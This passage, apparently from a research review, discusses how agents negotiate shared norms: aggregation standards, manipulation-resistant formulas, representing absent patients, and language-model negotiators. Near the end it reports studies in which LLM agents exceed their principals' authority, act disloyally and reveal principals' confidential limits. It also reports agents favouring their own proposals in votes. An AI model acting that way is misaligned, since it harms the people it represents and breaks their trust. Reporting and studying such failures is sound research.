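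They proved that only p = q = 1 meets all three. If q is greater than 1, a reviewer can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose one reviewer wants a paper to get 1 and another wants it to get 0. The agreed recommendation is then 0.5. If the first reviewer asks for 2 instead, the agreed recommendation becomes 1, which is what that reviewer wanted.

If q is 1 but p isn't, the formula can give the paper with better recommendations a lower score. Suppose three reviewers give one paper 2, 0 and 0, and another 0, 1 and 0. The first paper has the better recommendations, but with p = 2 it gets 0.25 and the second gets 0.30. With p at infinity, the formula can even override a unanimous recommendation.

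When p and q are both 1, each paper gets the median of its recommendations (the lower of the two middle ones if the number of reviewers is even). A reviewer whose recommendation is above the median can't change the median by raising that recommendation. Likewise, the first friend can't raise a median of 3 by reporting a different score for the private car's safety.

The theorem applies only to this family of formulas. It assumes that every reviewer reviews every paper, that they agree on the criteria scores, and that they all have the same influence. If agents can set their own influence, as in the method with groups, they can manipulate even a median. If the friends used distances instead of squared distances, but still divided them by 1 − weight, the agreed safety score would be a weighted median. By claiming a weight of 0.85, the first friend would outweigh the other three combined and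 raise the score from 3 to 7. To protect against lying, a designer needs to choose p = 1 and also fix each party's influence in advance.

This protection disadvantages the worst-off party. The egalitarian end of the scale, where the formula gives the most weight to whoever is furthest away, is also open to manipulation, because a party can pretend to be further away than it is.

### Calculation compared with bargaining

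Consent is the biggest difference between the two approaches. The stacked protocol requires every party to accept a deal, so the legal department can refuse any norm that sacrifices privacy. In a calculation, the department submits its values and gets a result it cannot refuse, even if it is outweighed on the point it cares about most. The group method lets an agent limit how far it will move, but the case studies set this limit for people without asking them.

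A designer could restore some of this power by giving each party a minimum utility that the program must satisfy, much like the minimums for single values that Sileno and Zurek propose. A party's minimum would serve as its disagreement outcome. It would also bring back the weakness of bargaining, because there may be no set of norms that meets everyone's minimum.

A calculation usually requires the parties to reveal more than a bargain does. A *Nova* agent sends only the norms it wants, while a central program needs every party's complete value system. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues present their decentralised method as better for privacy, since agents share data only with their neighbours and no single server holds everything. But each agent starts from its true value system and shows its current position to its neighbours, so its first message reveals that whole system to them. In the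 case studies, every agent could also reach every other agent. For the hospital and the agency, a trusted central program might well be more private than the decentralised method.

Calculation scales much better than bargaining. A solver can choose from 5,000 norms in a few minutes, and the group method handled 876 people. Aydoğan and colleagues tested *Nova* with only two parties and one norm, and bargaining among hundreds of parties, each with a veto, would probably never end. But a program can only choose from the norms on its list or tune the numbers in them, whereas two bargaining agents can edit each other's proposals and arrive at a norm that nobody had suggested.

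Neither approach stops parties from gaining by dishonesty. In *Nova*, an opponent can repeat an extreme demand until the deadline, and in a calculation, a party can exaggerate a weight. The calculation is easier to fix because a designer can prove properties of a formula before anyone uses it, and a proof already exists for p = q = 1. A bargaining agent, however, has to cope with whatever strategy its opponents invent.

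Separate group agreements don't settle a norm that everyone has to share. If the municipality's eight groups lived in eight different areas, each area could have its own energy policy, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest. But the method groups people by their values, and people with different values may live next door to each other. One group alone also can't become the energy provider for the whole country. The hospital has the same problem, since it can't keep a patient's file closed for the legal department and open it for the agency. The groups would still have to vote or bargain over the shared norm. With one agent for each group, eight parties would negotiate instead of 876, although each agent would represent an average that some members of its group might reject.

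## Whose values count in the agreed norms

*Nova* is meant to let all agents participate equally, according to Aydoğan and colleagues. The agents take turns making offers, and each can refuse a deal. But in the hospital scenario, the patients have no agent. They are only a role in the ontology, so the norms governing their records depend on what three other parties want.

Fair representation requires that everyone the norms affect be present, in person or through an agent, that the agent have an accurate record of their values, and that those values carry due weight in the result. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) makes the same division for AI systems that combine the views of a whole society, and calls the three issues standing, measurement and aggregation.

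Giving agents equal turns in a negotiation does not ensure that everyone's values count equally in the agreed norms. Only invited agents get turns. An agent that has misunderstood its principal may use its turns to argue for the wrong values, and an agent that needs an agreement has less bargaining power than one that can walk away.

Baum argues that designers have to settle all three issues before the process starts. The process can reconsider them later, but only in the way its designers set up. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

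### Three standards for due weight

Suppose the hospital has one agent, the agency has another, and both have accurate records of their principals' values. They have narrowed the choice to three norms. A lets the whole agency read patient records, B lets one officer read them with a case, and C lets one officer with a case read them without names. The utilities are invented:

| Norm | Hospital | Agency | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
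|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | **0.28** | 0.4 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.225 | **0.45** |

Under the utilitarian standard, the best norm is A, because it has the largest sum of utilities. Under the Nash standard, named after the mathematician John Nash, the best norm is B, because it has the largest product. A product depends on proportional changes, so doubling the hospital's utility from 0.2 to 0.4 outweighs a 30% loss for the agency. Under the egalitarian standard, which many researchers associate with the philosopher John Rawls, the best norm is C, because it leaves the worst-off party with the highest utility.

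*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) explains that all three belong to one family of formulas with a parameter for aversion to inequality. Setting the parameter to 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the product, and infinity gives the worst-off rule. In this example, A wins when the parameter is below about 0.4, B wins between about 0.4 and 4.3, and C wins above that.

Utilities have no natural unit, so the choice of scale can change the result under two of the standards. If the hospital's agent had used a scale twice as long, its figures would be 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, and both the sum and the worst-off rule would switch to B. The Nash standard would still pick B, because doubling one party's figures doubles every product. Moore and colleagues point out that the sum compares different groups' utilities directly, which is hard to justify.

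Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, show that treating everyone equally doesn't single out one standard. The sum and the worst-off rule both ignore which agent is which. Both also always pick something, pick only options that every agent likes best when there are any, and give choices that don't change abruptly when utilities change slightly. They differ in how they treat uncertainty.

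Suppose half of the agency's requests concern a security case. Under a "split" rule, officers get full access in security cases and none otherwise. Under a "nameless" rule, they always get records without names. Each cell gives the hospital's utility, then the agency's:

| | Security case | Other request | Average | Each party's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split rule | 0.3, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.3 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.3, 0.3 |
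| Nameless rule | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The sum favours the split rule in both situations and on average, but not in the worst case. The worst-off standard favours the nameless rule in both situations and in the worst case, but not on average. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos proved that this is the only difference between the two standards. If a choice that wins in every situation must also win on average, only the sum meets all the conditions, and if it must instead also win in the worst case, only the worst-off standard does. Parties who know how often each situation arises therefore have some reason to prefer the sum, and parties who have no idea have some reason to prefer the worst-off standard.

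### Fallbacks and patience

The products above apply only if both parties get 0 when the talks fail. The full Nash rule multiplies the parties' gains over their disagreement outcomes, which are what each would get without a deal. If the hospital would get 0.3 without a deal, A is worse for the hospital than no deal. B gives 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and C gives 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the rule now selects C.

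A good fallback helps the agency in the same way. If it could expect 0.45 from a court and the hospital would get 0, A would win with a product of 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11, compared with 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 for B. This makes the Nash rule a plausible prediction of what two hard bargainers would agree on. It is less convincing as a standard of fairness, because a party may have a poor fallback through no fault of its own. For example, a patient with only one hospital within reach can't credibly threaten to go elsewhere.

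Patience also gives a party bargaining power. The stacked protocol extends the economist Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, in which two parties divide a fixed benefit and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. To a party with a discount factor of 0.9, a deal in the next round is worth 90% of the same deal now.

The party making an offer has to leave the other just enough that waiting wouldn't pay. Let x be the first proposer's share, y the share the other party would keep if it were making the offer, and d1 and d2 their discount factors:

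`x = 1 − d2 × y`

`y = 1 − d1 × x`

Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

`x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)`

With discount factors of 0.9 for the first proposer and 0.8 for the other party, the first proposer gets 0.2/0.28, or 71%. If the less patient party goes first instead, it gets 36%. If both have a factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 53%, and this small advantage comes from going first.

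In the hospital case, the agency may have an investigation to run while the records stay closed, so delay probably hurts it more. The percentages wouldn't apply to *Nova*, because Rubinstein's parties have no deadline and each knows how patient the other is. But taking turns clearly doesn't make two parties equally powerful.

### Adding the patient

Now suppose the patients get an agent too, and that the three norms are worth 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 to them:

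| Norm | Sum | Product | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.084 | 0.3 |
| C | **1.75** | **0.18** | **0.45** |

All three standards pick C, so including the patients matters more here than the choice of standard. Other numbers could give a different result, but there is some evidence that standards often agree in practice. Moore and colleagues compared the sum and the Nash product on existing data. The two disagreed in about 1.5% of nearly 99,000 cases from a collection of moral dilemmas, and in 0.7% of 12,600 cases about self-driving cars. In scenarios with random numbers, they disagreed 17% of the time. Moore and colleagues treat these figures as rough because they depend on how the data are turned into utilities.

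Baum's example of a missing party is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Driving faster saves them time, but the pollution affects everyone else. In one study that Baum cites, energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming. People outside the car would have no say, however carefully it combined its passengers' preferences.

### Who speaks for the absent

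Somebody has to appoint the patients' agent. If the hospital does it, the hospital chooses who it negotiates against. A patients' association would be more independent, but its members are more likely to be people with long-term illnesses than emergency patients.

The agent would also have to represent thousands of people who disagree. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests borrowing from the law on fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to act in other people's interests. A fiduciary who serves several beneficiaries must also treat them impartially. This duty would stop the agent from working only for the patients who complain the most, but it wouldn't determine how much privacy one patient should give up to make another safer.

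Some people affected by a norm can't appoint an agent. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and thinks that leaving children out may do limited harm as long as their parents have a say. Future generations are at greater risk, because people tend to care less about the distant future. An agent for future patients would have to guess their values, and could reasonably focus on irreversible harm, such as a leak of genetic data that also concerns a patient's future children.

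Other people could take part but don't. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) discusses participatory budgets, in which residents propose and vote on local projects. The 2023 round in Paris, among the most successful, attracted 137,622 voters, about 6.5% of residents. Low turnout tends to benefit wealthier people. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest estimating the whole population's values and considering them alongside the votes. In earlier work with real data, Serramia and colleagues found a compromise of this kind that satisfied both voters and non-voters well.

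This is a sensible way to represent people who are busy, but it is more doubtful for those who refuse on principle. A patient who thinks the agency should not be negotiating over medical records at all would reject all three norms, and an estimate of how she ranks privacy and security can't represent that objection.

Parties can also try to change whose values count. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could alter the make-up of the society whose values a system combines, in the extreme case through fertility policy or genocide. In a milder version at the hospital, the agency could fund a patients' group that cares a lot about national security.

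### Counting heads or groups

Suppose 90% of patients have ordinary illnesses and 10% have a stigmatized illness. A shared archive open to all staff is worth 0.8 to each patient in the majority and 0.2 to each in the minority. An archive that staff can open only with the patient's permission is worth 0.6 and 0.7 respectively.

If the two groups count equally, the restricted archive scores higher, 1.3 to 1.0. If every patient counts equally, the open archive scores higher, with an average of 0.74 against 0.61. Compared with the restricted archive, the open archive gives each patient in the minority 0.5 less and each patient in the majority only 0.2 more, but the majority is nine times as large.

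Counting groups protects the minority here, but it lets whoever defines the groups decide how much each person counts. In the original scenario, the hospital has two agents, one for the administration and one for the legal department, while the agency has one. If both hospital agents had the hospital's utilities from the first table, the sums for A, B and C would be 1.4, 1.5 and 1.4. B would then have the highest sum instead of A, only because the hospital sent two agents.

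The worst-off rule doesn't have this problem, because copying an agent doesn't change the lowest utility. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) makes the related point that an egalitarian compromise between two disagreeing agents stays the same however many others join one side. Organisations then gain nothing by sending more agents, but a view shared by ten thousand patients also counts no more than a view held by one.

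A designer who combines the two ways of counting can end up helping the wrong group. Moore and colleagues give a version of the worst-off rule that multiplies each group's utility by its share of the population. If a tenth of the people had a utility of 1 and the rest had a utility of 0.2, the small group would score 0.1 and the large group 0.18. The rule would therefore prioritize the small group, which already has everything it wants. This didn't affect the main experiment, because the groups there were the same size.

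### When the record is wrong

An agent can take part in the negotiation and be given due weight but still argue for the wrong thing. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of "security", which some people associate with gun control and others with having a gun to defend themselves. The hospital could have a similar problem with "patient safety", which may mean quick access to a patient's history to a physician, but to a patient hiding from a violent partner may mean that nobody can find out where she is.

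Their remedy is to split the label, for instance into "public security" and "personal security", so that people disagree openly about priorities instead of using one word for two things. This works once somebody has noticed the double meaning. Physicians writing a vocabulary might never notice it, because they all mean the same thing by the word.

Whoever writes the vocabulary also determines which norms the agents can propose. If the hospital's legal department wrote *Nova*'s public ontology, the vocabulary that all the agents share, and forgot to include "records without names", no agent could propose C. All three standards would then pick B, even if the patients took part in the negotiation. Aydoğan and colleagues describe checks for contradictions, such as an entry that both promotes and demotes the same value, but these checks would not detect a missing entry.

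Even a good record of people's values goes out of date. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that value alignment is an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. It also noted that the agents' actions may shape how people's values develop. Patients who objected to officers reading their files might stop objecting after five years. The agent would find it hard to tell whether they had changed their minds or just given up, and only a change of mind is a good reason to update the record.

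### Which compromises people judge fair

If philosophers can't agree on a standard, one option is to ask people. Moore and colleagues asked American adults to imagine their local health department choosing between three proposals. Each proposal affected three equally large groups, for example by shortening their wait for an appointment. Participants picked the "best compromise".

In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. Another proposal cut it by $51 for all three groups. The unequal proposal has the higher sum of savings (203 versus 153), but the equal one has the higher Nash product (132,651 versus 10,201).

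| Share of responses when the two rules disagree | With charts | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 67–76% | 54% |
| Sum | 11–18% | 17% |

Random guessing would give each option 33%. Participants also preferred the Nash product to the worst-off rule and to versions of the sum with a penalty for inequality.

The responses to numbers without charts are hard to interpret. Only 42% of them chose the proposal that both rules favoured when the rules agreed, so many participants probably found the numbers confusing. The question's wording may also have helped the Nash product, because "compromise" suggests something that every group could accept. Asking which proposal does the most good might get a different answer.

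Moore and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study by Bruner preferred the largest total to the best result for the worst off, and that Frohlich and co-authors found something similar. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes a well-known experiment in which Frohlich and Oppenheimer studied people's preferences among four fairness principles. The experiment was based on Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea of choosing rules before you know your own place in society.

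These findings are reasonably consistent. People seem unwilling to sacrifice one group for a higher total, but also unwilling to give up a lot of the total to help the worst-off group a little. The Nash product is a compromise between maximizing the total and maximizing the worst-off group's outcome. However, participants in the study by Moore and colleagues were judging other people's outcomes, and the researchers had already decided which groups to list. Their answers therefore provide some evidence about how much weight each group should get, but not about who should be included.

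### Vetoes and egalitarian rules

A veto is the simplest protection for a weak party. A hospital with a fallback of 0.3 would veto A, however high A's total. But a veto protects only parties that have an agent, and it can block good norms. Suppose the patients have a veto and place a value of 0.9 on the closed records they keep if talks fail. Their agent would reject all three norms, including C, the best norm by every standard, and the agency would get no records, even for a serious security case.

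Egalitarian rules protect the weak without letting anyone block the result. But "egalitarian" has at least two meanings. It can mean helping the worst off or keeping the gap between the parties small, and Botan and colleagues proved that no rule can always do both. In their proof, one possible outcome is one change away from what the first agent wants and three from what the second wants, while another is four changes away from both. A rule that helps the worst off must choose the uneven outcome, while a rule that minimises the gap must choose the even one, although it is worse for both agents.

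Making everyone worse off for the sake of equality might sometimes make sense, though it seems perverse. In an example from Botan and colleagues, a kindergarten teacher choosing toys may prefer ones that no child really likes to ones that cause envy. A hospital has less reason to accept this trade-off. Agents can also sometimes gain by lying under both kinds of rule.

Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend choosing the standard to suit the decision. They suggest the utilitarian end of the scale when turnout is high and representative, and the Rawlsian end for ramps and other accessibility work, which benefits few people but matters a great deal to them. An intermediate standard could correct for low turnout among poorer residents. They say intermediate standards have no risk of bias, which is too optimistic because such a standard can still neglect a small minority. They acknowledge that finding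 the right point on the scale is hard.

Abia Alonso and colleagues also propose judging a combined value system by how close its decisions come to those each person would have made, a principle they call minimal decision divergence. This makes sense for the hospital, because patients have to live with the norm and will probably never see the group's table of weights. They offer these ideas as guidelines and haven't tested them.

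The designer usually still has to pick the standard. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri ask the agents instead. In one example, a citizen named Bob wants egalitarian decisions in a hospital but utilitarian ones about where to build metro stations. Their method combines the agents' preferences about standards into a single standard, then uses it to combine the agents' values.

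Asking people which standard they prefer gives them a say, but their preferences must then be combined somehow. Trevorrow and Ajmeri combine them under a range of standards and average the results, which is itself a designer's choice. They also recognise that people may not answer honestly. Someone whose values are in the majority benefits from a utilitarian standard, and so has a reason to claim to be a utilitarian. In tests with European survey data and partly invented preferences about standards, the method represented people better than competing methods did when people's preferred standards matched their personal values.

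### Teaching agents to help the worst off

Agents can also take the worst off into account when they learn norms, without any negotiation. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, worry that agents who learn from existing behaviour will copy its injustices, since the way a society treats its members may not be the way it should treat them.

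In one simulation, four agents collect berries, which they can eat or throw to each other. In one version, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. A Rawlsian agent checks how its action affects the lowest well-being in the group. It gets a reward of 0.4 if it raised this minimum and a penalty of 0.4 if it could have done so but didn't. A behaviour becomes a norm when at least 90% of agents have adopted it, the usual threshold, which in a group of four means all of them. One norm that emerged was that a healthy agent with berries throws one when its neighbour is doing badly.

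Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations for each type of society. Well-being is the number of days an agent could survive on its current health and berries:

| Average, allotment version | Ordinary agents | Rawlsian agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
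| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |

The differences in well-being are statistically significant, but the last two rows could be due to chance.

The rewards explain much of this result. An ordinary agent earns 1 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. A Rawlsian agent earns 0.8 for eating, but 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for a throw that helps the worst off, so its sharing is unsurprising. The increase in total well-being is more interesting, because the rewards don't target the total directly. It shows that helping the worst off doesn't always reduce the group's total.

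The method would be harder to use in the hospital because the simulated agents can see how everyone is doing, whereas a physician can't see how much a patient minds that an officer has read her file. The designer also chose the principle and decided whose well-being counts, so a patient who isn't part of the simulation would be no better off than under *Nova*.

### Reopening the agreement

If values change or somebody was missing, the parties can negotiate again. The research agenda that Ajmeri and Singh co-wrote goes in this direction.

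When every party has a veto, renegotiation favours whoever did well the first time. Suppose the hospital and the agency originally agreed on A, and the patients then get an agent. A is now the disagreement outcome, so it stays in force unless all three parties agree on a change. The agency gets 1.0 from A, so it will refuse both B and C.

An expiry date would help, because if A lapsed after two years and the records closed again, the agency would have to offer something to keep its access. But frequent renegotiation favours parties with permanent staff, since the agency can send the same lawyers every two years and most of the patients will have left.

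### Can a fair procedure produce an unjust norm?

Even if everyone is present, the records are accurate and each patient counts equally, the patients may choose the open archive, which exposes the 10% with a stigmatised illness to save the rest a little trouble. Many people would call this unjust, however fair the vote was.

One reply is that the procedure can't have been fair if it led to this norm, perhaps because the minority should have had more weight. That may be right in this case. But if we call a procedure fair only when we approve of the result, we are judging the norm directly, and the procedure's fairness gives us no further reason to accept it.

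Another reply is that decisions tend to be better when many people contribute to them. Baum points out that this needs an independent idea of what "better" means. If it only means what the group prefers, the argument is circular. If it means something else, the designers have brought in an ethical view of their own, which they wanted to avoid by using the procedure.

Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* distinguishes moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on whether an action is right, from social aggregation, which is a way of dealing with people's differing values. Negotiation is a form of social aggregation. It can find a norm that the parties accept, but their acceptance doesn't make the norm right.

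The objection is correct, but fair representation is still worthwhile. People who will suffer under a norm are often the first to notice what is wrong with it, and they can't point this out if nobody asks them. Sileno and Zurek give a similar role to discourse ethics and care ethics, which they treat as governing how affected people's views are heard and perhaps acted on.

The most practical answer is probably to set a few limits that can't be negotiated. The hospital could rule that no officer may see a patient's name without a court order. This would exclude A and B whatever their totals, and leave the parties to bargain over the details of C. Somebody has to choose these limits, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) concludes that adding up people's views can't settle questions this basic. It considers voting, discussion and civic engagement as ways of choosing the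 principles. The patients would need to take part in that process too.

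## Language models as negotiators of norms

A patient in the hospital's negotiation probably can't write an ontology or assign a number to how much she values privacy, but she can explain her worries in a few sentences. A large language model can work from that explanation without a list of roles and actions, and it can propose norms that nobody listed in advance, such as having a physician read the file and answer the officers' questions.

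Using a language model to negotiate means losing an inspectable score like the one behind each *Nova* offer. The model will give a reason for its offer if asked, but that reason is also generated text and may not match the process that produced the offer.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "values-as-text" and argues that it can't support reliable reasoning. In its example, a student asks a system instructed to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts does some of both. The instruction doesn't settle which of these counts as help, so the system has to reinterpret it in every new case. Plain text can also include things that aren't the principal's values, such as political slogans or options that the system suggested and the user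 simply accepted.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* describes a related loss of guarantees about system behavior. In classic multi-agent systems, a designer could prove that certain bad states would never occur as long as the agents followed the rules. With language-model agents, the norms are in the agents' instructions and training, and the system relies largely on the agents to correct themselves.

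### Two agents share out hospital beds

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate over hospital resources. Each case had eight patients with different illnesses, chances of survival and social backgrounds, and too few intensive care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and operating slots for all of them. Over three rounds, each agent proposed an allocation, justified it and responded to the other's.

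The first agent argued from one of six ethical frameworks, using passages that the software retrieved from a philosophical text such as Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Its partner was either neutral, with no framework, or biased, with instructions to put race, age, gender, wealth and citizenship ahead of medical need. With 50 groups of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of partner, there were 600 negotiations.

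To measure fairness, Chaki and colleagues gave each patient a score from 0 to 1, the share of the resources she needed that she received in any amount. They then combined the scores in ways that matched the frameworks. The utilitarian measure, for instance, adds up the scores weighted by each patient's chance of survival, while the Rawlsian measure is the lowest score of any patient. Here are the average Rawlsian results for the agents' final allocations under the five frameworks that the paper reports:

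| Framework | Aligned agent | Its neutral partner | Aligned agent | Its biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Egalitarian | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Rawlsian | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Prioritarian | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Care ethics | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The biased agent had the same instructions and the same patients in every row, so the differences in the last column probably come from the agent it was arguing with. It met half of the worst-off patient's needs when arguing with a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, but left her with almost nothing when arguing with a Rawlsian, who aims only to help that patient. The biased agent also influenced its partners, since every aligned agent's own allocation was worse for the worst-off patient when its partner was biased.

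Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness emerges from the negotiation, and that the agents can reach allocations fairer than either would have chosen alone. The averages don't show this, because they cover only final allocations, not opening ones. In the one negotiation the paper prints in full, debate made the allocations worse. The aligned agent's opening proposal used all 45 units of one medicine. The agents then added patients without freeing enough units for them, and ended up allocating 50 and 53. Neither corrected the mistake, and the worst-off patient's score in the aligned agent's allocation fell from 0.50 to 0.25.

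Agents also failed to score highest on their own framework's measure. The utilitarian agent scored 5.17 on the utilitarian measure, below the prioritarian agent's 5.54. Chaki and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards prioritarianism whatever framework they are given. Another possible explanation is that the scoring counts one nursing hour as much as twelve, so any framework that leads an agent to spread small amounts widely will do well on most of the measures.

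The paper's title refers to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. Chaki and colleagues infer that no form of debate can guarantee a fair outcome. This goes further than the theorem, which is about consistent group rankings and doesn't address whether a particular allocation of beds is fair.

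### Groups of models agree more than groups of people

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* repeats Frohlich and Oppenheimer's veil-of-ignorance experiment on justice with language models. In the original, 34 groups of five students had to agree unanimously on what to maximise: the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a cap on inequality. The replication gave the same task to groups of agents with student personas, then varied the models and the language of the personas:

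| Groups | Average with a minimum | Lowest income | Another principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (34) | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Models, main comparison (33) | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| US models (33) | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chinese models (33) | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| English personas (34) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin personas (34) | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish personas (34) | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

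In the main comparison, 88% of the model groups and 68% of the student groups agreed on the same principle. This difference of six groups could be due to chance, but the individual agents' rankings also moved closer to their group's choice than the students' rankings did. The models may have matched the students partly because the human experiment is famous and the models' training data probably included its result.

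The other results are more worrying for anyone who wants a model to represent them. Chinese models were almost as likely to maximise the lowest income as to choose the people's favourite. Switching the personas from English to Spanish nearly halved the number of groups that agreed on the people's favourite. A Spanish-speaking patient might therefore get an agent that negotiates differently from her English-speaking neighbour's, even if both gave the same instructions. If thirty patients' agents all run on one model and agree, their agreement may reflect the model more than the patients.

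Mixing models might make agents less likely to favor their own proposals. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had language models propose rules for legal problems involving AI, argue for them and vote. In groups of ten different models, agents voted for their own proposals between 3% and 44% of the time. In groups of five copies of one model, the figure reached 87% for Llama 2 and 74% for Qwen3. Hota and Jokinen attribute the difference to diversity, but the mixed groups were also twice as large, so each agent had more rival proposals to choose from.

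Wins in the mixed groups were also very unequal. Of the 90 rounds with a winner, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Llama 2 is older than Llama 3, so general ability alone doesn't seem to explain which models persuade the others.

### Agents that live under their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the laws that agents pass take effect, unlike the rules in *NomicLaw*. Five agents share a fishery for up to twelve rounds, and an agent that can't cover its needs drops out permanently. The agents debate in ordinary language, write proposed laws as short computer programs, preview each law's effects and decide by majority vote. The laws they pass then run automatically every round.

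When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of communities that survived without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, although this increase wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake could feed only four agents, the share rose from 0% to 2.5%. Agents often proposed expelling members, which would have left enough fish for the rest, but they nearly always voted these proposals down.

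Rehm then held repeated votes on slightly different versions of one expulsion law. Support was 8% when the preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% when the law delayed the expulsion to a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. At least two thirds of the voters mentioned the expulsion when explaining their votes on the delayed version, so they hadn't overlooked it.

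In another test, a sentence about duty to the community led 91% of agents to accept their own expulsion when fish were scarcest, while a sentence about self-interest reduced this to 2.5%. Information about procedure also had more effect than information about harm. Telling agents that expulsion required due process cut support for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the expelled agent would not survive cut it by 10.

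These results matter for norm negotiation because many norms are conditional. An agent that refuses to let officers read records today might accept a norm that lets them do so when the threat level rises, even if everyone expects it to rise next month.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with imposed rules that a search program had found in advance. In one game, six agents could pay into a shared pool, which grew by half before they divided it equally. On a score that combined productivity, survival and harm, groups got 0.33 without rules, 0.38 with their own rules and 0.47 with the imposed rules. The researchers then made the pool shrink by a quarter, so that every contribution destroyed value. The imposed rules still required full contributions, and groups using them scored 0.48, below the 0.51 for groups without rules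 and the 0.54 for groups with their own.

The imposed rules made agents pay to punish anyone who contributed too little. Niranjani and colleagues report that no group proposed punishment in 30 runs. They think self-governing agents are reluctant to sanction their own members. But their examples of the groups' rules include a 5% penalty for low contributions, which is a sanction in the usual sense. Evidently, the only kind of punishment the groups did not propose was the kind the punisher must pay for.

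In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, all with the same roles and a rule that proposals needed 70% of the vote. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mix of them. The outcomes ranged from stable government to the loss of the entire population, and models behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. Because there was only one town of each kind, some of these differences may be due to chance, but they suggest that testing an agent on its own isn't enough.

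### Fluent talk, poor deals

A negotiator who represents someone has to reach a good agreement, not just any agreement. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents made a deal 96% of the time, after an average of about six turns. But only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would have been better for one side without being worse for the other. The average deal wasted a fifth of the available joint value. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but 77% of the deals didn't include it.

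Negotiating over values is supposed to uncover shared interests. Language model agents may have more trouble with strategy than with understanding their counterparts. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), they can work out what the other side wants and move their offers towards it, but they usually get nothing in return.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether agents fulfil the duties that the law places on people who act for others. Seventeen models negotiated refunds, medical bills, rents and sales for a simulated principal. The principal set a limit, required the agent to ask before sharing certain documents, and sometimes tightened the limit halfway through. To succeed, an agent had to reach a deal within its authority, or walk away if no such deal was possible, without being disloyal, exceeding its authority or revealing secrets.

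The success rate ranged from 6% to 75% depending on the model, and 48% of all agreements broke at least one duty. Models revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the messages of a simple rule-based agent, its principal's gain fell from 70% of the best achievable result to zero. However, Liu's scripted opponent always exploits a revealed limit, which real opponents often fail to do.

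That rule-based agent succeeded 92% of the time without the extra sentence, well ahead of every language model. Its rules drew on knowledge of how the scenarios were built, which gave it an advantage. Liu tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, with reasoning turned off or set low, so the strongest current models may do considerably better.

### When one side has the weaker agent

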